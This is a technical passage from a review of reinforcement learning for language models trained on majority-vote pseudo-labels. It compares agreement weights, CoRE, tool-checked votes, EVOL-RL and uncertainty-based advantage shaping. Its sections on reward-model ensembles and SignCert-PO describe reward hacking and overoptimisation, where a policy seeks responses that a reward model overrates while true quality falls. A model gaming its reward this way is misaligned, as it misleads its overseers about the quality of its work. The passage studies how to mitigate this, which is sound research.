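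A weight can also change how much each subject contributes to training. Suppose half of the prompts are algebra, with an average agreement of 0.8, and half are geometry, with 0.4. If every prompt had its subject's average agreement, geometry would supply 55% of the total signal under plain GRPO and 38% with $s = p$. The model would then get less signal from the subject it is weaker in. This may be better if its geometry labels are mostly wrong, but the weight makes the same shift if they are mostly right.

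### Counting the signal in a batch of 100 prompts

Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, with ten responses to each. For 50 of the prompts, eight responses match and the majority answer is right 80% of the time. For the other 50, three responses match and the majority answer is right 40% of the time. These accuracy rates are close to Ding's for gpt-4.1-mini reasoning step by step. The table shows the sums of the mean absolute advantages.

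| Prompts | Number | Plain GRPO | With $s = p$ | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agree, label right | 40 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| Eight agree, label wrong | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Three agree, label right | 20 | 18.3 | 5.5 | 12.8 |
| Three agree, label wrong | 30 | 27.5 | 8.2 | 19.2 |

The weight removes nearly as much signal from right labels (19.2 units) as from wrong ones (20.8 units), but the share of the signal that comes from right labels rises from 59% to 68%. That share matters more than the total because Adam largely makes up for a smaller overall scale.

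But counting by labels treats all wrong labels as equally bad, when many do no direct harm. With GRPO's normalisation, a right label adds $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to the prompt's success rate, in arbitrary units, and a wrong one subtracts $q\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $q$ is the share of responses that are correct. If $q$ is 0.1 for half of the prompts with wrong labels and zero for the rest, the high-agreement prompts contribute +15.0 in total and the low-agreement prompts +8.2. Weighting by $s = p$ reduces these totals to +12.0 and +2.5. This cuts the immediate improvement by about 38% and the signal by 47%, so if the optimiser fully restores the scale, the weighted batch produces about 17% more improvement than the unweighted one.

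That advantage applies only to the first updates. At the start, sampling one response to each of the 100 prompts would give 40 correct answers on average. If training continued until the model always gave its current majority answer to each prompt, 60 would be correct. The low-agreement prompts would supply 12.5 of the extra 20, because a correct majority answer that starts at three responses in ten can gain far more than one that starts at eight in ten. Weighting by agreement speeds up learning on prompts where agreement is already high and delays it on those that offer most of the improvement.

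The exact figures depend on the assumed accuracies and leave out learning across prompts. The direction of the result is more robust, since it depends only on a fair number of narrow majorities being right.

### Labelling the wrong answers

On an uncertain prompt, it is often easier to identify a wrong answer than the right one. *What If Consensus Lies?* therefore withholds the positive label when the vote is weak and penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. It measures uncertainty token by token, and this was higher on average for incorrect responses than for correct ones on all four benchmarks compared. The difference was larger on AIME 2024 (0.288 against 0.208) than on MATH-500 (0.272 against 0.245). In a run on AMC problems, the negative labels were almost always accurate, though a rare answer in a scattered vote is usually wrong anyway.

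The model also learns less from a negative label than from a positive one. If the penalised answers have a combined share $f$, a small update raises the success rate by about $fq/\beta$. The freed probability is split among all the remaining answers in proportion to their shares, so a leading answer that is wrong can gain too, and the correct answer gains nothing if $q = 0$.

The ablation on Qwen2.5-3B bears directly on whether to discard doubtful prompts. Scores are in percent.

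| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Positive labels for every majority | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| No negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Negative labels for all rare answers, certain or not | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| Plain majority training | 2.6 | 39.4 |

Without negative labels, the method assigns no label when the vote is weak, and it did worse than training on every majority. This result is not clear evidence against discarding uncertain prompts, because the model still trained on them. The reward also contains a small term that favours low uncertainty, and on a prompt with no labels this is the only reward left. GRPO's normalisation scales it up to full strength, which trains the model towards its most confident answers.

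Strict thresholds can leave a model with too little to learn from. According to the failure analysis, this caused the 3B model's loss on Minerva. Rounding and equivalent formulas split the votes for the correct answer on physics problems, so the program withheld the label too often. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the selective method reached 41.6% on the same benchmark, while plain majority training peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated.

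### Electing a correct minority

Two methods are designed to change which answer wins the vote. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links responses that share a final answer. The links are stronger between responses that have similar reasoning and high confidence, meaning a high average log-probability per token. Every response starts with equal influence, and a repeated calculation shifts influence towards responses with strong links until one group holds all of it and supplies the label.

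If all the links within a group are equally strong, a correct group of $n$ responses beats a wrong group of $m$ when

$$c_{\text{right}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the links. For eight correct responses against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links must be 3.3 times as strong. Similar reasoning can't achieve that alone, because with the published settings it varies the strength only between 0.55 and 1. Confidence does most of the work. The gap Mehrish and Vascon observed lowers the requirement to about 0.95. But it would also let the eight responses win a simple vote weighted by the same confidences, by about 27.6 to 24.

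Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved on the starting model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Confidence-weighted voting was 1.2 points behind CoRE. CoRE's advantage was most consistent on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where it beat confidence-weighted voting in 13 of 14 comparisons. However, some of those entries need checking, because the standard deviations printed for Qwen3-8B on these levels are identical to those for Qwen2.5-7B in all eight cases, which is probably a copying error.

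CoRE also weights prompts, but its weight measures how closely the responses in the winning group are linked and depends little on the group's size. For $n$ equally linked responses, the weight is $c(1 - 1/n)$. A winning group with eight of 64 votes therefore gets a weight of $0.875c$, compared with 0.125 under $s = p$. So CoRE achieved its gains while only mildly reducing the weight of prompts whose winning answer had a small share of the votes.

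Confidence still comes from the policy, which can be confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues distinguish between rewards based on the policy itself and rewards grounded in outside evidence, and warn that errors become more correlated as independent evidence disappears. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds some outside evidence by having a second model turn each response into a short Python program and run it. A response gets five votes instead of one if the program's output matches its answer.

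For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8% and on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 74.6%. It also beat plain voting in the other 13 comparisons. The checks changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. The MATH-500 changes affected about 64 problems, but accuracy rose by the equivalent of eight correct answers, so many of the changes evidently did little good.

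Only 39% of the responses the verifier approved were correct, compared with roughly 14% of those it rejected (calculated from its reported accuracy, precision and recall). A signal this weak is better used to give approved responses extra votes than to exclude rejected ones, which proved less reliable. This kind of check also misses errors in setting up the problem. For example, a program that computes (60 + 40)/2 will confirm the wrong average speed of 50 km/h.

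The gain can be much larger when the checker is reliable. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, majority training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while votes checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

### Keeping the minority answers alive

Training can avoid eliminating minority answers even if no method can yet identify which of them are correct. EVOL-RL, Zhou and colleagues' method, keeps the majority label and adds a reward for unusual reasoning. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how much each response differs from the others. Majority responses receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and minority responses receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, more unusual responses receive a higher reward.

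If six of ten responses give the majority answer and the other responses are spread evenly over their ranges, the most unusual minority response gets an advantage of about −0.9 and the most repetitive gets about −1.5. Plain GRPO gives both −1.22, and an agreement weight would shrink that penalty equally for both. If the leading answer has less than about a sixth of the votes, the most unusual minority responses get a positive advantage.

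Among MATH-500 prompts whose majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct response fell from 45% to 38% between steps 40 and 105 under plain majority training, but rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on AIME 2024 without labels, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 17.1% with EVOL-RL and 4.6% with majority training. Its chance of giving at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 42.0% with EVOL-RL and 18.5% with majority training.

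The novelty reward explains only part of this. EVOL-RL also rewards randomness in the choice of tokens and widens the upper clipping limit, as ADPO does. In the AIME run, accuracy on AIME 2025 was still 15.9% without the novelty reward but only 6.6% without the randomness reward. The novelty reward mattered more in training on MATH-500, where removing it cut the 16-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. Neither reward identifies the right answer, so a correct minority answer survives longer but still has to win a later vote.

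### When there is nothing better than the vote

A defender of agreement weights can reply that they are safe and add little computation. They use votes that have already been collected, so they need no verifier, embedding model or access to token probabilities. Unlike a filter, they keep the prompt in the training set, and a weight updated during training can rise if the model's answers later converge for good reasons. The alternatives also depend on a usable signal in the responses. CoRE did no better than voting where there was no coherent group of correct responses, as with Mistral-Nemo on AIME.

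The saving in computation is often small. CoRE uses the same responses as the vote and adds little computation. Tool checks increased token use by 61% with 64 responses per prompt. With 16 responses, training with tool checks reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than majority training with 64.

Safety depends on how often narrow majorities are right. If $a$ is that proportion and $\bar q$ is the average success rate on prompts with wrong labels, training on a doubtful prompt raises its own expected success rate when

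$$a(1-p) > (1-a)\,\bar q.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\bar q = 0.05$, this holds whenever more than about 7% of the labels are right. Harm to other prompts raises the threshold by an unknown amount, but the increase would have to be large before discarding most of the signal became the safe choice on ordinary competition problems. The weight is easier to justify for badly posed generated questions, which have no right answer to learn, and for tasks far beyond the model's ability, though training collapsed even on such tasks with Wang and colleagues' more cautious updates.

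## The relation to uncertainty-weighted learning

The standard statistical rule for combining measurements of unequal quality gives more weight to those with more signal and less to those with more noise. An agreement weight is a rough version of this rule. Deriving the rule for training prompts shows how steeply the weight should vary with agreement and what assumptions are behind it.

### The best weight for a noisy signal

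Suppose there is one direction in which correct labels on any prompt would move the model, at least on average. Prompt $i$ contributes this direction with strength $c_i$, plus random noise of variance $v_i$ that has nothing to do with the noise from other prompts. If training multiplies each contribution by a weight $s_i$ and adds them up, the squared signal divided by the noise variance is

$$R = \frac{\big(\sum_i s_i c_i\big)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2 v_i}.$$

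Raising one weight slightly adds signal in proportion to $c_i$ and noise in proportion to $s_i v_i$. If the ratio of the two differed between prompts, moving some weight to the prompt with the better ratio would increase $R$. At the best setting the ratio is the same everywhere, which means

$$s_i \propto \frac{c_i}{v_i}.$$

Label errors lower $c$. If an error reverses all of a prompt's advantages with probability $e$, the prompt contributes on average $(1-e) - e$ of its correct signal, so $c = 1-2e$, the same factor that random flips produce. A label that is right half the time therefore has $c = 0$ and should get no weight. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses this case, where one decision flips the rewards of a whole group, and finds an added variance proportional to $4e(1-e)$.

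The table compares four rules for a batch in which half the labels are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, with equal noise.

| Rule | Weight at 90% accuracy | Weight at 60% accuracy | $R$, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight, $1-2e$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Weight equal to accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 89% |
| Drop the less accurate half | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 74% |

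If agreement equals accuracy, the second row is the weight $s = p$. Its ratio between the two kinds of prompt is only 1.5, compared with 4 for the best weight. It recovers over half of the loss from equal weights, but dropping the doubtful half of the prompts recovers more. Equal weights need about 36% more prompts to match the best weight, so even the largest possible gain here is moderate.

The assumption of equal noise is fairly accurate because label flips are a small part of the noise. If they were the only noise, $v$ would be 0.36 for the accurate labels and 0.96 for the others, and the best weights would differ by a factor of more than ten. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.02 between the gold gradients of different prompts, so nearly all of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt, whether or not its label is right. GRPO also evens out the noise by giving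 every group the same sum of squared advantages, regardless of the vote.

If every prompt had the same error rate, all the weights would be equal and the rule would change nothing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses this to explain why flipping 10% of verdicts on grade-school mathematics problems did not cause the 20% loss of signal expected from $1-2e$. Only Adam removes the common factor, although the paper also credits GRPO's normalisation. *Rate or Fate?* gives the average gap between the advantages of good and bad responses as $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. At a success rate of one half, flipping 10% of verdicts lowers this gap from 1/0.5 to 0.8/0.5, so the normalisation does not remove the shrinkage.

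In practice, *Noise-corrected GRPO* is limited to one pair of error rates, estimated for the whole training set, and it leaves rates that differ by prompt to future work. An agreement weight is, in effect, a guess at those per-prompt rates, and it takes little compute.

### What a wrong label contributes

The formula $1-2e$ treats a wrong label as the exact reverse of a right one. Majority labels don't usually behave like that. Let $a$ be the probability that the label is right, and let $k$ be the strength with which a wrong label pushes against the useful direction, relative to the strength with which a right label pushes along it. Then

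$$c = a - (1-a)\,k.$$

When $k = 1$, this is again $1-2e$. When $k = 0$, wrong labels neither help nor harm, and $c = a$. So if agreement equals accuracy, $s = p$ is the best weight when wrong labels do no harm, which is odd because the method is motivated by the harm they do.

The value of $k$ depends on how many responses in the group are correct. As a stand-in for it on a single prompt, we can use the cosine between majority and gold advantages from the earlier analysis of label errors, with its sign reversed. Take two kinds of prompt:

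| Prompt | Label right | Correct responses when the label is wrong | $k$ | $c$ | $1-2e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in ten agree | 80% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Three in ten agree | 40% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.2 |

The flip formula gives the second prompt a negative weight, which would mean training against its majority answer. The better estimate is clearly positive and gives a ratio of 2.2 between the two prompts. Setting $s = p$ gives a ratio of 2.7, which is slightly too steep here. Whether a weight equal to agreement is too steep or too gentle therefore depends on the data, and a designer without gold labels can't tell which. The effect on other prompts also belongs in $k$, and it could even make $k$ negative. In Wilson and colleagues' first batch, some labels that were all wrong still pushed the model in the gold direction.

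Agreement is also not a calibrated estimate of accuracy, since the same majority share can correspond to very different accuracies on different tasks and models. A few hundred gold labels would be enough to fit a curve that maps majority share to accuracy, but the curve would go out of date during training.

A model's errors are not independent when it repeats the same mistake across many problems. The best weight for each of these problems is then far lower than accuracy on that problem alone suggests. This lack of independence is especially harmful because these prompts often have high agreement.

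The rule also requires the prompts to share a direction, just as averaging several thermometers makes sense if they all hang in the same room. Insofar as the model learns something different from each prompt, weighting the prompts doesn't improve any estimate and only affects what the model learns first.

### Doubt that data could remove, and doubt that it could not

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, such as motion blur, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the model's parameters. Enough data of the same kind would remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

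When a question has no answer key, the closest equivalent to the first kind of uncertainty is ambiguity in the question. The earlier request for a prime number between 20 and 30 allows both 23 and 29, and no amount of training can determine which one to give. The remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ divided by 13 has only one correct answer, 9, so a model that gives different answers on different attempts needs more training.

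To measure epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal run a network many times with random parts of it switched off and observe how much the output changes. Sampling ten responses from a policy does not measure this uncertainty, because all ten come from the same parameters. Suppose we trained two copies of a model on different data. On the prime question, each copy answers 23 half the time and 29 the other half. On the remainder question, one copy always answers 9 and the other always answers 5. If we pool the copies' answers, the votes split evenly on both questions. But a program that samples only one copy gets a split vote on the prime question and a unanimous one on the remainder question, so it detects the ambiguity of the first but not the epistemic uncertainty about the second.

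In practice, a single policy's answers often also vary when it doesn't know the right one, which is why agreement predicts accuracy at all. Agreement therefore reflects both ambiguity and ignorance, in proportions that depend on the question. AnchorLoop compares the executor with its frozen predecessor, which is a crude test for uncertainty due to ignorance because it uses only two models, one descended from the other.

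### Learned noise weights and reward-model ensembles

Kendall and Gal also turned the rule for noisy measurements into a training method. Their network estimates a quantity such as the distance to each point in an image, and predicts a noise variance $\sigma^2$ for each estimate. With true value $y$ and estimate $f$, the loss is

$$\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2.$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives noisy points less influence, as the rule requires when all points carry equal signal. The logarithm keeps the network from predicting a high variance for every point. If the squared error is 4, the loss is 2.00 with $\sigma^2 = 1$, 1.19 with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and 2.32 with $\sigma^2 = 100$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error. Their methods improved on networks without uncertainty estimates by 1 to 3%.

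The labels in that work come from outside the network, so a confident wrong estimate produces a large error, and training has to change either the estimate or the variance. With majority labels, a mistake shared by most of the samples becomes the label, so it looks like clean data.

Later work applied the idea to reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses and then score new ones. They are used for tasks like summarising, where no program can check the answer. Training against a reward model for too long leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds, then scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or their mean minus a multiple of their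 variance.

A larger reward model stood in for human preferences. With best-of-n sampling, which generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, ensembles improved final quality by about 30%, and by about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, combining the ensemble's conservative scores with a small KL penalty prevented quality from declining. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and this reduced quality.

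The ensemble penalty subtracts the reward models' disagreement from the reward, which changes how the responses to a prompt compare with each other. An agreement weight instead shrinks the advantages to set how much the prompt as a whole influences training. If the reward models disagree equally about every response to a prompt, the penalty lowers each reward and the group mean by the same amount, so the advantages in GRPO don't change.

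Ensembles also take a lot of compute, since every response needs several scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposed AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model but needs that model's training data.

### Discounting verdicts that a small change would reverse

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), uses the sign of a response's advantage, which determines whether training makes the response more or less probable. For each response, it computes how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

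A typical reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, the features $h$, and then takes a weighted sum of them with weights $w$. The advantage of response $j$ is its score minus the group's average score, or $w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average of the features. If $w$ changes by an amount of length $\varepsilon$, the advantage changes by at most $\varepsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

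$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

This number is small when the response scores close to the average, or when its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO replaces the advantage with the worst value that a change of length $\varepsilon$ could produce, which amounts to multiplying it by

$$\rho_j = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the response's features lie at a distance of 2 from the average, an advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.3 and an advantage of +0.1 becomes −0.1. The sign can change because Ono and colleagues let the weight go below zero. The method sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of each batch has its sign reversed. That fraction was 40% in the headline experiment, so the term "down-weighting" understates what the method does. A version that stopped the weight at zero would separate the effect of ignoring doubtful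 verdicts from the effect of reversing them.

The main test used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. The table gives the percentage of a model's summaries that a larger reward model preferred to the human ones.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 |
| Penalty from an ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 |
| BSPO, which keeps the policy near familiar responses | 40.4 | 78.3 |
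| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 |
| Weight by advantage size alone | 54.3 | not reported |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 |

The Pythia figures are averages over three runs, and the gap to Dr. GRPO is far larger than the variation between runs. The ranking also held with a judge from another model family, Gemma 3, which preferred 43.7% of SignCert-PO's summaries and 13.3% of Dr. GRPO's. The method made no difference on Qwen.

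Most of SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over Dr. GRPO on Pythia comes from preventing a late decline. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and stayed near there. If training were stopped at each method's peak, the gain would be about six points. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses worked almost as well as SignCert-PO, bringing Dr. GRPO to 57.6% in a single run. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO reached 62.3%.

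The fraction of reversed signs needs tuning. At 10%, Pythia did no better than with Dr. GRPO, and on Qwen larger fractions steadily lowered the score. Ono and colleagues chose the setting using the measure they report, which requires access to the judge. They conclude that the method does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. But with a reward model that had been trained for 20 passes over the prompts and had begun to overfit, all six settings on Pythia scored between 43.0% and 56.1%, against 64.1% for Dr. GRPO.

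Weighting by the size of the advantage alone gave 54.3%, or about 85% of the gain. This variant sets $\Delta_j$ to $|A_j|$ divided by a constant and ignores how unusual the response is. The size of the advantage is informative here because a reward model gives graded scores, and a response that scores near the average could easily have fallen on the other side of it. Majority voting gives only 0 and 1, and GRPO then gives larger positive advantages to weaker majorities. A rule that gives more weight to large advantages would favour those majorities, so this weighting, the main part of SignCert-PO, can't be applied to pseudo-labels unchanged.

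In their Bayesian analysis, Ono and colleagues consider a probability distribution over reward-model weights, centred on the trained ones. The average advantage over that distribution equals the original advantage, so a trainer who only wanted the best estimate would change nothing. Any benefit from scaling the training signal must therefore come from caution, which can help when the policy actively searches for responses that the reward model overrates.

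### An uncertain reward or an uncertain policy

SignCert-PO measures uncertainty about the reward, while semantic entropy and the majority share measure how widely the policy's answers vary. Either kind of uncertainty can be high when the other is low. A policy that solves a problem half the time is very uncertain, but a gold label leaves no doubt about which responses deserve the reward. Conversely, a slightly different reward model might have scored a summary lower even if the policy is certain, in that it always writes the same kind of summary.

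Majority voting links the policy's uncertainty to uncertainty in the reward, because the same responses are both the policy's output and the evidence for the label. An agreement weight relies on this link to treat the policy's uncertainty as a measure of the reward's. When an answer key or a proof checker supplies the reward, this reason for the weight no longer applies.

### More weight for uncertain decisions

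Several methods for verified rewards do the opposite and learn more from uncertainty. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, start from an experiment on 20 mathematics problems for each of two models. They cut off correct and incorrect responses at a point where the model was either confident or unsure about the next token, then let the model continue 64 times from each cut.

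When Qwen3-4B-Base continued from points in its correct responses, it reached a correct answer again 57.8% of the time from confident points and 39.0% from unsure ones. From points in its incorrect responses, it reached a correct answer 7.0% of the time from confident points and 16.3% from unsure ones. Success at an unsure point is therefore fragile and worth reinforcing, while failure at a confident point tends to recur and needs correcting.

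Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO) distributes a response's advantage over its tokens according to the model's uncertainty at each one. If $h_t$ is the uncertainty at token $t$, scaled from 0 to 1, the token's weight is proportional to $e^{\kappa h_t}$ when the advantage is positive and to $e^{-\kappa h_t}$ when it is negative. The default $\kappa = \ln 4$ lets weights within a response differ by up to a factor of four. If half the tokens in a correct response have $h_t = 1$ and half have $h_t = 0$, their weights are 1.6 and 0.4 respectively. In an incorrect response, the two weights are swapped.

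The ablation tried every combination. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Rewards concentrate on | Penalties on confident tokens | Penalties spread evenly | Penalties on unsure tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure tokens | 31.00 | 26.73 | 25.36 |
| All tokens evenly | 26.08 | 24.48 | 22.89 |
| Confident tokens | 23.99 | 23.07 | 22.56 |

Accuracy changes in the expected direction along every row and column, which is better evidence than the best cell alone. On Qwen3-4B, which already reasons well, EAPO averaged 72.4%, only about two points above GRPO. Yeo and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well the model's uncertainty matches the real importance of each decision.

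A trainer could combine EAPO with an agreement weight, because EAPO's token weights average 1 within each response and so leave the prompt's total advantage unchanged. But when the majority label is wrong, the advantage has the wrong sign, and EAPO would put extra reinforcement on the exploratory steps that led to the wrong answer.

*Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Uncertainty-aware Advantage Shaping (UCAS), which applies the same idea to whole responses. UCAS compares the model's average token confidence in each response with its confidence in the rest of the group. It multiplies a correct response's advantage by 1.22 if the model was one standard deviation less confident than average, and by 0.82 if it was one standard deviation more confident. It swaps these factors for incorrect responses. UCAS then subtracts up to 0.01, in the best setting, from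 each token's advantage, subtracting the most where the model was most confident.

UCAS raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from DAPO's 41.2 to 47.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 50.5 to 56.7 for the 7B model. The token deduction alone accounted for 3.9 points on the smaller model. That is a large gain from changing advantages of around 1 by at most 0.01, though a small penalty that always discourages confidence can add up over a long training run.

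Xie and colleagues present UCAS as the opposite of SEED-GRPO, which shrinks updates on uncertain prompts. They list SEED-GRPO at 54.7 on the 7B model, two points below UCAS, and at 43.5 on the smaller model, 3.8 points below. These results don't settle which approach is right, because SEED-GRPO compares prompts with one another, while UCAS compares responses to the same prompt.

### Rewarding a stated doubt

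A model can also output an admission of uncertainty instead of an answer. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why fixed rewards for such admissions work badly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission 0.8. If eight responses contain five correct answers, one wrong answer and two admissions, the mean reward is 0.825, so GRPO penalises the admissions. If they contain one correct answer, five wrong ones and two admissions, the mean is 0.325, and the two admissions together get more reinforcement than the correct answer. As a result, the model stops admitting uncertainty on easy tasks and may give only admissions on hard ones.

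UCPO, short for Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization, normalises correct and wrong answers among themselves. An admission then gets the advantage of a correct answer multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u,$$

where $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses. In the easy example $\gamma$ is 0.04 and each admission gets +0.02. In the hard one $\gamma$ is 0.49 and each gets +1.10, so the two together about match the correct answer's +2.24.

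For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, the share of answered questions that were correct rose from 20.1% with GRPO to 28.5% with UCPO. On multiple-choice questions it rose from 49.3% to 58.6%. However, we calculate from the published scores that correct answers fell from 49% to 36% of all questions, while wrong ones fell from 51% to 17%. Zeng and colleagues point out that some of the lost correct answers were lucky guesses. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

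The method needs an answer key because a majority vote can be wrong. If the five wrong answers in the hard example were identical, the vote would count them as correct and the one correct answer as wrong. The method would then treat the hard example like the easy one and give each admission of doubt +0.02 instead of +1.10, even though the doubt was justified.

### The same formula with and without an answer key

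The rule $c/v$ can give uncertain prompts either more or less weight, because $c$ depends on how much the model can learn from a prompt as well as on the prompt's label. In the simple model of GRPO with a single adjustable number, the expected change is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of rewarded responses. The square root is 0.30 for a prompt where nine responses in ten are rewarded and 0.49 for one where six in ten are. With gold labels and equal noise, the second prompt should therefore count about 1.6 times as much as the first.

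Suppose the majority label is right 90% of the time for the first prompt and 60% for the second, and that an error fully reverses the signal. We then multiply the signal strengths by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.24 and 0.10. The first prompt should now count 2.4 times as much as the second, solely because the source of the label has changed.

Even with an answer key, boosting uncertain prompts isn't always justified. Their gradients may be noisier, especially when only one or two responses out of eight succeed, and a larger $v$ lowers the best weight. A small batch or an unstable run favours discounting these prompts, as SEED-GRPO does, while a large batch and a model that has stopped exploring favour boosting them. EAPO and UCAS avoid part of this conflict by shifting the emphasis within a prompt. All three methods have a reliable sign for the advantage, whereas a narrow majority leaves that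 sign in doubt.
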